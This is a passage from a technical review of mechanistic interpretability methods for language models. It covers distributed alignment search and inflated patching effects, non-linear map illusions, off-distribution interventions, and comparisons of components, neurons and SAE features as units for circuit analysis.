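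Wu and colleagues also think the experimental evidence is weak. Since GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these prompts right, they consider flipping 4.2% of predictions a failure to find anything. They add that the logit difference can fall by a large percentage when nothing of interest has changed. For example, it halves if a name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025.

That warning matters little here, because the average logit difference was about 3.5. A 46.7% fall in that difference lowers the odds for the right name from about 33 to 1 to roughly 6 to 1. Wu and colleagues' own results also show that a component can have a real role despite a low flip rate. They trained a DAS direction separately in each head of layer 8, including two S-inhibition heads known to carry the position signal, and every head scored 0%.

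Wu and colleagues' criticism of the factual recall experiments is stronger. In one experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only needs to produce one answer, so many directions could probably do it. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on others.

They would regard well-supported cases as evidence of latent causal structure in the network. That is reasonable if the question is what the network can do when someone edits it, but claiming that the network uses the direction on ordinary inputs requires more evidence.

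### Why a part can exceed the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a general explanation. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source's state and the base's state at a site. Let $w$ be the gradient of the metric there, which gives the metric's response to a small change in each coordinate. To first order, meaning that we ignore any curvature in this response, whole-state patching has the effect $G$, and patching along a direction $d$ of length 1 has the effect $e(d)$:

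$$G = w\cdot\Delta, \qquad e(d) = (w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta).$$

The effect of a direction is thus a product of how far the patch moves the state along $d$ and how strongly the metric responds to $d$. For any complete set of directions at right angles to one another,

$$\sum_j e(d_j) = w\cdot\Delta = G.$$

A part therefore has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the effects of the other parts have a negative sum. In the three-neuron network, the three directions in the rotated description contribute +1, −1 and +1 per unit change in $x$, for a total effect of 1.

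For a single pair of inputs, the largest effect of any direction is

$$e_{\max} = \tfrac12\big(w\cdot\Delta + \|w\|\,\|\Delta\|\big),$$

and the direction that achieves it lies halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$. It exceeds $G$ unless $w$ and $\Delta$ point the same way. In the three-neuron network it would move the output about 2.08 times as far as the whole state does.

Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate the theorem in two dimensions. Let the input change the state by $\Delta = (1,0)$.

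| Gradient $w$ | Whole state | Best direction | Direction at right angles to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.207 | −0.207 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

In the first row, the best direction lies at 22.5° to $\Delta$, and patching along it moves the state by (0.854, 0.354). The metric adds the two coordinates, so the effect is 1.207. But the input never moves the second coordinate, so the network doesn't produce that 0.354. Patching the remaining direction moves the state by (0.146, −0.354). This cancels the shift in the second coordinate and has an effect of −0.207.

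The negative effect is therefore not a separate mechanism that opposes the variable. The direction (1, 0) matches the change in the state exactly but scores only 1, so any direction that scores higher here is less accurate.

In the second row, the first coordinate is disconnected and the second is dormant. Patching the whole state has no effect, but patching only along the direction halfway between the two coordinates has an effect of 0.5. Makelov and colleagues' illusion is therefore an extreme case of the same geometry.

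### Changing only the training objective

Whether a search finds such a direction depends on its training loss. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the intervention pushes the network harder towards the source's answer, until the network is nearly certain of it. A squared error with the total effect as its target penalises overshooting as well as undershooting.

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared these objectives on 90 tasks in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They trained single directions in the last layer's output at the final position, where patching the whole state always gives exactly the total effect. Training started from the same random directions for each objective. In 1,124 combinations of task and model, some direction could significantly exceed the total effect, and training with cross-entropy found one in 1,096 of them. The median effect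 with cross-entropy was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model. With squared error, the learned effect was typically within about 3% of the total.

Almost all the exceptions were tasks about words such as "ever", which need a licensing word such as "no". The models gave "ever" a probability below 1% on the base prompts. Lowering a probability that is already so small reduces the cross-entropy loss only slightly, so optimizing it stopped short of the largest possible effect, as the theory predicts.

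Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the number-agreement pairs so that only number changes, and cross-entropy DAS still exceeded the total effect in all 84 cases. This is evidence against the explanation that a second feature, changing along with the variable, offsets some of the variable's effect when the whole state is patched.

They could also predict the size of the problem before training. When the test pairs all contrast the same two answers, the gradients share nearly one direction. If $\theta$ is the angle between that direction and the average change in the state, then

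$$\frac{e_{\max}}{G} = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right).$$

The median angle was 79.7°, which gives a ratio of about 3.3. Predictions from the angle typically came within 2–6% of the largest effect a search could find.

### Effects at sites where whole-state patching shows none

At earlier layers, patching the whole state at one position usually produces only part of the total effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared patching learned directions with patching the whole state at 18,221 such sites in six small models. Directions learned with cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of them.

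As a stricter baseline, they also measured how much patching a site's whole state added to the effect of patching one other part of the sentence in the same layer. At 4,300 sites, whole-state patching had no significant positive effect by either measure, but patching the DAS direction did. The median DAS effect at these sites was 4% of the total effect, but about one in ten exceeded 43%. A map of DAS scores would show all of these sites as places where the network holds the variable.

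Much of the subspace's extra effect comes from changes in attention. In the movie review described earlier, copying the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 produces about a tenth of the total effect, while patching just the DAS direction there produces 86%. The DAS patch makes the last word attend more to "cherished". When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their values from the base run, the DAS effect fell to 9%.

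The same algebra shows how this can happen. If $a$ is the gradient of a head's attention score at the site, patching the whole state changes the score by $a\cdot\Delta$, and patching only the direction $d$ changes it by $(a\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta)$. The second quantity can be large when the first is zero. However, this account didn't predict where such effects would occur any better than simpler measures did.

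Using the total effect as the target for the squared error doesn't solve the problem at these sites, because a single site often shouldn't produce that much. The resulting directions still had larger effects than patching the whole state, and at 4,354 sites they had an effect where the whole state had none. When Tanyel and Ayvaz kept the same loss but used the site's own whole-state effect as the target, the learned effects were close to it. That agreement is partly a result of training on that target, but it does show that the objective controls the excess.

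A direction can have a larger effect than the whole state without being trained. Outside the IOI tasks, patching along the average difference in state had 0.88 times the summed effect of patching the whole state, and patching along the average gradient had 0.93 times. Patching along the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times the effect.

### Checking a learned effect against the whole state

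Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a three-step check for any published effect of a learned direction.

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, with an uncertainty interval. Include what the site adds when another part of the sentence is patched too.
2. Report the learned effect as a ratio to it. If the ratio is reliably above one, attribute the excess to the training objective.
3. If whole-state patching has no reliable effect, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

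They also recommend freezing attention in every case. The table shows their results for four sites in Qwen2.5-0.5B, with each effect given as a multiple of the total effect. The first three come from the movie review, and the last from a prompt that ends "I felt very".

| Site | Learned effect | Whole-state effect | Ratio | Learned effect lost when attention is frozen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
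| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 3% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| Last layer, final position | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | About 0 | – | 12% |

The comparison changes the meaning of CausalGym's ranking, in which DAS came first. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the benchmark's released code swapped the base and source positions, which affected 19 of its 29 tasks. After they fixed this, simple methods such as the difference between class averages scored close to whole-state patching, while DAS still scored above it. DAS leads because its objective rewards large effects, so its lead doesn't show that it locates variables better.

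The check measures only the size of an effect, which doesn't show whether a direction is the right one. In the three-neuron network, $v$ has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so it would pass. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated would fail, because its effect (140.7%) is larger than that of the whole residual stream (123.6%). Yet other evidence supports that direction. For example, it has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most changes the name movers' attention.

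A null result from whole-state patching is also ambiguous. The site has no net effect for these inputs, but it could contain two real signals that cancel, or one that another component duplicates. The check is therefore most useful for rejecting the inference from "this direction changes the answer" to "the network uses this site".

### Maps that can fit almost any hypothesis

DAS allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction permits curved, non-linear maps between a network's states and the hypothesised variables. Some networks do seem to represent variables non-linearly, so there is a reason to want such maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that without any limit on the map, every network fits every algorithm for the task it solves, given five conditions:

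- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Each layer gives different inputs different states, so no information is lost.
- Each layer has at least one state that leads to each possible output.
- The order of the algorithm's steps can match the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third conditions. If every input has its own state and every answer has some state that produces it, an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. The states identify the base and source used in a patch, so the map can send each pair to a state that gives the required answer.

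The paper also trained such maps, using invertible neural networks in place of rotations. In a small network that compares two pairs of objects, rotations fitted the hypothesised variables much worse at the third layer than at earlier layers, which suggested where the network uses those variables. The non-linear maps scored almost perfectly at every layer, so their scores gave no indication of where the variables are used.

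On the IOI task, non-linear maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% on language models with random weights. They also fitted an IOI algorithm to trained models too small to do the task. In the largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model had finished training.

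These scores came from held-out examples, so testing on new data isn't enough to rule out the problem. A powerful map can learn to do the task by itself, and will then work on new examples too. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a map can be learned from limited data. The score for one hypothesis, that the network copies its first input, stayed near 50% even with the non-linear map. Further experiments suggested that a larger map would be needed.

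The usual response is to keep the map linear. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, do so because success with a non-linear map is weaker evidence. This restriction excludes lookup tables, but it also excludes any variable that the network represents non-linearly. It doesn't prevent inflated effects either, since even a single direction can have a larger effect than the whole state.

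Muratore and Mathis also change the training target. The researcher lists the possible answers and trains a subspace so that the patched model's probabilities for them match the model's probabilities on the source. On science questions, the resulting subspace tracked the model's own answers, including wrong ones, better than one trained on the correct answers did. This target doesn't require the patched model to be more certain than the original model was. But it still comes from the complete source run, and a site may contribute only a small part of it. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested a related objective that matches the source's distribution over next words, and the trained subspaces still had effects at 3,720 sites where whole-state patching showed none.

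### States the network never produces

A patch can also mislead by putting the network into a state that no input would cause, whether it changes a learned direction or individual neurons. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius $r$ in the plane of two neurons. Taking the first neuron's value from a point at the right edge and the second's from a point at the top gives a state at a distance of $r\sqrt2$ from the centre, outside the disc. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that patching individual coordinates will eventually do this for any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. Whole-state patching at least copies a vector that the network computed, although the rest of the run still comes from another input.

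Leaving the natural range is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. It is what the paper calls pernicious if the new state activates a pathway that is silent on natural inputs. In the paper's example, a layer receives four numbers and passes them to three ReLU neurons:

$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),\\
u_2 &= \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5),\\
u_3 &= \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).
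\end{aligned}$$

The network outputs "A" if their sum is positive. Class A has two natural states, (1,0,1,0) and (0,1,1,0), and class B has (0,0,1,0) and (0,0,1,1). The first A state activates only $u_1$, the second activates only $u_2$, and the B states activate nothing. No natural state activates $u_3$.

A common intervention adds the difference between the class averages, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). This leaves $u_1$ and $u_2$ at zero and sets $u_3$ to 0.5, so the answer changes to "A" entirely through $u_3$, a neuron that never fires for a real A. For the second B state, the intervention works through $u_1$, which is an ordinary route. An average success rate of 100% would not show this difference.

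The paper suggests projecting patched states back into the region between natural ones. In this example, that turns both patched B states into (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which activates nothing, so the answer stays "B". The projection removes both the false success and the effect that used the ordinary route. The projected state isn't natural either, since it lies halfway between the two real A states.

Another remedy is to add a term to the DAS training loss that penalises the distance between the patched vector and the average of natural vectors that have the intended values of the variables. With a small weight on this term, patched states in a 7-billion-parameter language model moved closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. On artificial data, subspaces trained this way also worked better on classes left out of training.

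Neither remedy distinguishes harmful departures from harmless ones, and even a small departure can be harmful. A patch along one direction never moves the state further than whole-state patching does, but it can activate a pathway that whole-state patching leaves inactive. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) addresses how to tell the two kinds of departure apart and identifies a basic obstacle. In a real network, nobody knows which patches succeed for the right reason, so researchers have no known cases on which to test a detector.

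## The same models measured with different units

Most of the comparisons so far are between studies that differ in model and task as well as unit. A few studies change only the unit, which gives a better idea of how much the choice of unit matters.

### Circuits of components and circuits of neurons

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, built circuits for six tasks in five language models of up to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification (IOI), multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. For each task and model, they built one circuit from components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) and another from hidden MLP neurons. The models have 234 to 1,188 components and 229,376 to 350,208 neurons.

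For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated every unit's effect on the log-probability of the right answer and kept the top 10% of units as that prompt's circuit, $C_i$. The task's circuit, $S$, contains every unit that appears in at least half of the prompts' circuits. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

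To measure specificity, let $\Delta_A^B$ be the fall in accuracy on task $A$, in percentage points, when the units in task $B$'s circuit are set to zero. The specificity gap for task $A$ is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B.$$

A gap near zero means removing the task's own circuit does about as much harm as removing another task's. Another measure, necessity, is the extra accuracy lost by removing the task's circuit instead of a random set of other units, divided by the model's original accuracy. The random set is meant to have the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks as the circuit.

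They used two scoring methods, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) and RelP, the method Arora and colleagues used to find their circuits of hidden neurons. Both estimate the effects of patching without a separate run for each unit.

| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
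| Mean specificity gap, units set to zero | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Mean specificity gap, units set to their averages | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |
| Mean necessity, units set to zero | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Mostly the same components matter across a task's prompts, but they matter about as much for other tasks. The neurons that matter are much more specific to the task, but few of them recur across its prompts. Li and Subramani conclude that components are too coarse to isolate what is special about a task, and that neurons are too fine to characterise the task as a whole.

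One mechanism could produce both results, so they don't conflict. Suppose an MLP block has 1,000 neurons and each prompt relies on a different 100 of them. The block appears in every prompt's circuit, so its reuse is 100%. Each neuron appears in only a tenth of the circuits, below the threshold of one half, so neuron reuse is zero. If two tasks rely on separate neurons in this block, removing the block damages both tasks, while removing one task's neurons damages only that task.

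### How much of the contrast comes from size

The component circuits contain a small share of the model's components, but many contain most of its MLP computation. Under EAP-IG, the addition circuit consists of about 24 of the 26 MLP blocks in Gemma-2-2B and includes all 28 in Llama-3.2-3B. The average neuron circuit in Gemma-2-2B, by contrast, contains 2,242 neurons, less than 1% of the total.

Some of the lack of specificity therefore seems unavoidable. Two circuits that each contain 22 of the same 26 blocks must share at least 18. Removing either circuit would probably ruin almost any task, which leaves little room for a specificity gap. The necessity scores have a related problem, because a circuit with 24 of the 26 blocks leaves only two others for a matched control. The control must therefore have removed fewer blocks than the circuit did.

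Li and Subramani varied circuit size, and the results suggest that size explains part of the contrast. When they kept the top 30% of neurons per prompt instead of the top 10%, the specificity gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points under EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 14.8 under RelP. When they kept only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit became specific in most models, but at 5% and above, nearly all component circuits had gaps close to zero. The main exceptions were the two Gemma models under RelP, with gaps of about 13 points at 10%.

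No setting removes comparable amounts of computation with both kinds of unit. Even at the 30% setting, the largest neuron circuit in Gemma-2-2B contains only about 15% of the neurons. A fairer test would remove the same share of MLP neurons in both conditions, choosing them by block in one and individually in the other.

The threshold explains less of the gap between component and neuron reuse. Requiring a unit to appear in 85% of prompts' circuits lowers mean component reuse under EAP-IG to 60.8%, but neuron reuse drops to almost zero. Having fewer components than neurons doesn't explain the high component reuse either. If each prompt's circuit were a random tenth of the components, hardly any component would appear in half of the circuits, so reuse would be close to zero.

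Ablating units by setting them to zero can push a network into unnatural states, so Li and Subramani repeated the experiments with each unit set to its average over corrupted prompts. The difference between components and neurons remained, as the table shows, and the specificity gap for neurons grew slightly.

Component circuits are not task-specific on average, but the circuit for addition does contain a task-specific part. Li and Subramani took only the components that appeared in every prompt's circuit, then removed those that belonged to one task's circuit but not to another's. Removing addition's exclusive components eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, removing the exclusive components reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

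### The indirect-object exception and SAE features

IOI doesn't fit the pattern for neurons, because removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. One likely reason is that this search covers only MLP neurons, while the known IOI circuit in GPT-2 small consists of attention heads. If the newer models also use heads to choose the name, this search couldn't have found the units that matter most.

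Li and Subramani also tried SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, using public dictionaries of about 16,000 features for the residual stream after each layer. These features can capture what both attention heads and MLPs write to the stream.

| Gemma-2-2B, EAP-IG | Components | Neurons | SAE features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reuse | 91–100%, depending on the task | 9.4% on average | 17.3% on average |
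| Specificity gap, as a share of original accuracy | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |

Features thus behave much like neurons on these measures, and most of their advantage in reuse comes from addition, where reuse is 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Feature circuits are smaller, averaging 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons. To test whether feature splitting had lowered reuse, Li and Subramani tried dictionaries four times as large on three tasks. Reuse stayed the same on two and fell slightly on addition. The extra splitting in the larger dictionaries therefore can't explain much of the inconsistency, although the features in both sizes could already be too fine.

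Removing the feature circuit for IOI, the 256 features that recurred across at least half of the prompts, also left accuracy at 100%. But when Li and Subramani removed the top 10% of features for each prompt, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20, a drop in probability by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, and that the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

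This is plausible, but the two removals differ in size. Each prompt had at least 10,700 features with non-zero scores, so its top 10% contained more than 1,000, about four times as many as the recurring set. One could separate the explanations by removing the same number of top features of an IOI prompt with a different name.

The SAE's reconstruction error may also have limited the effect of removing the 256 features by preserving some information about the right name. Li and Subramani held this error at its clean value in every layer, and it accounted for between 6% and 53% of the variance.

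### When the scoring method changes the circuit

The two scoring methods often disagree about which units belong in a circuit. Across models and tasks, the rank correlation between their component scores averaged only 0.36. The overlap between two circuits is the number of units they share divided by the number that appear in either. For the same task, EAP-IG and RelP circuits had an overlap of 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. Changing the task while keeping EAP-IG changed the component circuit less than changing the method did, with an average overlap of 0.56 between circuits for two different tasks.

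The direction of the patch may explain part of the disagreement. Li and Subramani evaluated RelP on the corrupted prompt, which approximates denoising, while EAP-IG averages over points between the corrupted and clean prompts. In GPT-2 small, noising and denoising highlighted different heads for IOI, so we shouldn't expect RelP and EAP-IG to give identical rankings.

The broad contrast between components and neurons appears under both EAP-IG and RelP, so it is better supported than any particular list of components. Component circuits have high necessity under EAP-IG (0.56) but not under RelP (0.11). Removing a RelP component circuit does only slightly more damage than removing a random set of components.

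### Do grammar and reasoning use separate circuits?

In the human brain, the regions that process language seem largely distinct from those for reasoning and other kinds of thought. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for a similar division in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They used five tasks that test formal competence, such as subject-verb agreement and the plurals of invented nouns, and five that test functional competence, including IOI and recalling a country's capital.

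They began with edges, the connections through which one component affects another. For each task, they took the smallest set of top-scoring edges that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance when every other edge carried values from a corrupted prompt. They then compared circuits by overlap, defined as above, and by cross-task faithfulness, which is how much of the model's performance on one task another task's circuit can recover.

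The edge circuits showed little evidence of a separate grammar system. Median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. Cross-task faithfulness separated the groups somewhat better. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 or 0.05 across the groups, depending on which group supplied the circuit. Even within a group, one task's circuit typically recovered little of the performance on another task.

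Hanna and colleagues then rebuilt the circuits from nodes (heads and MLPs) and from neurons, meaning individual coordinates of a component's output. Most circuits still overlapped little, and those for formal tasks didn't overlap especially with one another. But the separation in cross-task faithfulness became clearer with both units. When they clustered the tasks by which circuits could perform them, all the formal tasks grouped together, separate from the functional ones.

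Formal tasks therefore don't share one distinct set of units, whether the units are nodes, neurons or edges, but the strength of the evidence for shared function depends on the unit. Circuit size may contribute to that difference. Node circuits included about a quarter of the model and neuron circuits a similar share, while edge circuits averaged roughly 0.7% to 3%. A larger circuit is more likely to include what another task needs. But size alone should also help formal circuits on functional tasks, so it doesn't easily explain why formal and functional tasks separate.

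Tasks that use the same components can also differ in their edges. Hanna and colleagues found every MLP in every edge circuit, which fits the heavy sharing of MLP blocks that Li and Subramani report. But the edge circuits had little overlap, because two tasks can use the same MLP through different connections. Removing the edges common to all the circuits lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

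### Scoring several units on the same variables

Circuits concern whole tasks, so these comparisons don't test which unit best matches a particular variable. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), does test this. It proposes a causal model for each task and scores different units by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on the same variables. For many of the test pairs, a patch must change one variable without changing the others.

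Distributed alignment search (DAS) learned a subspace for each variable. A trained mask selected which neurons, principal components or SAE features to patch. Here too, "neurons" means coordinates of the residual stream. The table gives some of the results as percentages, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable and model | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE features | Whole vector |
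| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position of the right option, Gemma-2-2B | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Letter of the right option, Gemma-2-2B | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| Continent of a city, Gemma-2-2B | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Country of a city, Llama-3.1-8B | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Carried 1 in addition, Llama-3.1-8B | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
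| Carried 1 in addition, Gemma-2-2B | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |

DAS has the highest average in every row except the last, where Mueller and colleagues judge all the results to be at chance. SAE features generally do no better than neurons. The order can change if we compare only each method's best layer. For the letter of the right option, copying the whole vector scores 100% at its best layer, slightly above DAS. This is expected because whole-vector patches at the last position succeed almost automatically near the output.

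According to the neuron scores, a selected set of coordinates can carry much of a variable, but the mask may select many of them. This is consistent with the evidence that variables usually don't align with single coordinates. The lead of DAS may partly be an artifact of training, which can find directions that have a larger effect when patched than they have in the network's normal operation. IIA limits this problem on pairs where the correct prediction is no change, because a stronger patch doesn't raise the score there. However, it doesn't rule out subspaces that work through otherwise dormant directions.

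Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no variable for the carried 1, or may represent it non-linearly. The studies of addition described earlier found number representations based on circles, which would let a model add without carrying. If the models add this way, no choice of unit would give a high score for the carried 1.

For IOI in GPT-2 small, they also compared whole heads with subspaces inside them as locations for two variables, the position of the repeated name and its identity. The best assignment of whole heads placed position in heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6, and identity in head 8.10. Its mean squared error was 2.45 for position and 2.82 for identity, while DAS, using subspaces, reached 2.20 and 2.08. Whole heads separate the two variables to some extent, but parts of heads separate them better, especially for identity.

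The benchmark's other track compares circuits, which requires a common measure of size for different units. It counts each edge from component $u$ to component $v$ in proportion to the share of $u$'s neurons that the circuit includes:

$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v)\in C}\frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|}.$$

Including a whole node therefore adds as much to a circuit's measured size as including all its outgoing edges. On IOI in GPT-2 small, with similar scoring methods, the average distance from the full model's behaviour across circuit sizes was 0.27 for node circuits and 0.03 for edge circuits. Much of the edge circuits' advantage may come from this way of measuring size, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge, because a node counts as all its outgoing edges even if only one of them matters.

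### Later results on the benchmark

Newer methods outperform DAS on some variables. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on two variants that add non-linear functions to DAS. In Llama-3.1-8B, the simpler variant raised average IIA from 58% to 70% for a city's country and from 75% to 84% for its continent. It made no real difference for the carried 1 (53%, compared with 54% for DAS). The more flexible variant did about as well as the simpler one on the city variables.

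Arad and colleagues warn that a non-linear map may learn a variable the model doesn't use, and call for more controls. They also say the more flexible variant uses its extra network only during training. If so, some of its gain could come from a better search for the subspace rather than a more flexible unit.

The original ranking also placed units learned without supervision below DAS, but that ranking is now less clear. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides activation space into regions with their own local directions, then uses the benchmark's trained masks to select among them. These units beat DAS on the continent variable and came within two points of it on the other tasks tested in Llama-3.1-8B. The weak results for SAE features may therefore come from how SAEs divide activations rather than from a general weakness of unsupervised units.

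Neurons can also do better with a different search. *PLOT* (2026) uses the same task of comparing two pairs of objects, on which Geiger and colleagues found that whole neurons did much worse than a rotation. It searches all 48 hidden neurons in a small network's three layers at once and reaches a high IIA, similar to that of DAS, without a rotation. Geiger and colleagues' result may have depended on their search or on the particular network they trained. Neither experiment establishes whether neurons are good units for this task in general.

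Comparisons are also clearer when the units have equal capacity. A mask may select any number of neurons, but DAS uses a subspace with a fixed number of dimensions. Muratore and Mathis gave their learned subspaces the same number of dimensions as the benchmark's DAS subspaces, and included random subspaces of that size as a baseline. When they repeated one experiment three times, the scores varied by about 0.9 points, so a difference of a point or two between single runs is weak evidence of a real difference.

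### Finding a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to identify MLPs in the early-middle layers of GPT-2 XL that seemed to be natural places to edit a fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether finding where a model stores a fact shows where to edit it. They found that the layers picked out by causal tracing didn't predict where editing worked best.

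The mismatch makes sense because causal tracing measures what a layer's activations contribute to the existing answer, while editing changes the layer's weights so that it contributes to a new one. A layer that contributed little to the old answer can still be a good place to insert a new one, provided later layers use its output. The dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues studied may explain some of these cases.

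An edit can also succeed on the chosen fact but change other behaviour. Li and Subramani cite a 2023 paper by Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues showing that editing techniques can have this problem, called low specificity, and argue that components shared between tasks may add to it. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Changing the weights of one of these blocks could therefore affect many tasks.

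However, Li and Subramani removed whole blocks and didn't edit any facts. They accept that their results apply less directly to interventions on directions. A rank-one edit changes how a block responds along one direction of its input, so it may leave most of the block's other functions intact. To predict the edit's side effects, one would have to measure how strongly other prompts activate the edited direction. The overlap between circuits of whole blocks doesn't measure this.

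## What a result with one unit shows about another

Researchers often test one kind of unit and draw a conclusion about another. For example, someone who patches an attention block and finds no effect may skip testing its heads. Someone who patches every head and finds no effect may conclude that attention doesn't carry the variable.

### Four inferences

Here, the whole is a larger unit, such as one layer's attention block, and the parts are the heads inside it. A result is positive if the effect exceeds a chosen threshold, and null otherwise.

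Removing a group of units together can have no effect even when removing only some of them does. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave Pythia models four labelled examples of a hidden rule, such as "answer A if the two numbers add up to more than 7", and asked for the label of a fifth. Some heads, the "writers", supported the correct label, and others, the "cancellers", suppressed it. For one family of rules in Pythia-410M, removing the eight writers lowered the log-probability of the correct label, relative to the wrong one, by 0.25. Removing the six cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing all 14 heads left it unchanged. Wang measured these effects on 500 prompts not used to sort the heads.

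Wang assembled that set of 14 heads, which is not a natural unit such as a layer, and only one of the six combinations of model and task showed complete cancellation. But the heads in a single layer could have opposing effects in the same way. The table lists this case with three from earlier sections.

| Inference | What breaks it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole is null, so every part is null | Parts push in opposite directions | Wang's heads: −0.25 for one group, +0.29 for the other, 0.00 together |
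| Every part is null, so the whole is null | The parts can replace one another | Three heads with the same value: patching one never changes the answer, but patching two does |
| The whole is positive, so some part is positive | Each part's share falls below the threshold | Four features for plural nouns: 0.25 each against a cut-off of 0.3, but 1 together |
| A part is positive, so the whole is positive | Patching the part alone creates a state that patching the whole doesn't | An MLP in GPT-2 small: 46.7% for a learned direction, −8% for the whole MLP |

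None of the four inferences holds in general, and they form two logically equivalent pairs. "If every part is null, the whole is null" is equivalent to "if the whole is positive, some part is positive", so a counterexample to one refutes both. The same is true of "if the whole is null, every part is null" and "if a part is positive, the whole is positive". Keeping all four separate is still useful because a researcher with a null result needs to know what to test next, while one with a positive result needs to know how far it extends.

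### When the inferences are safe

Suppose the effects of $n$ parts add up exactly to the effect $E$ of the whole. If no part has an effect larger than $\varepsilon$ in size, then

$$|E| \le n\,\varepsilon,$$

and at least one part must have an effect of at least $|E|/n$. Twelve heads that each account for less than 1% of the total effect can therefore account for at most 12% together. The bound is much weaker for neurons. An MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden neurons, so even if each accounts for less than 0.1%, the MLP could account for the total effect three times over.

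These bounds hold only if the parts together make up the whole. The twelve heads of an attention block do, since patching all of them gives the same result as patching the block's output, but SAE features don't, because they leave out the reconstruction error. Researchers often describe a circuit as a list of connections between components but test it by keeping every outgoing connection of any component where a listed connection starts. This mismatch can inflate published scores. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the listed connections, and in such a case most of the measured accuracy comes from keeping whole components.

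The bounds also require that the effects add. Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed that a unit's interaction with the rest of the network is small when the two prompts are close, and zero when the later computation is linear over the range of states that the patches cover. Units can still act jointly when each one's interaction is zero, as the three heads that carry the same value do, so a researcher should also patch the parts at the same time and compare the result with the sum of their separate effects.

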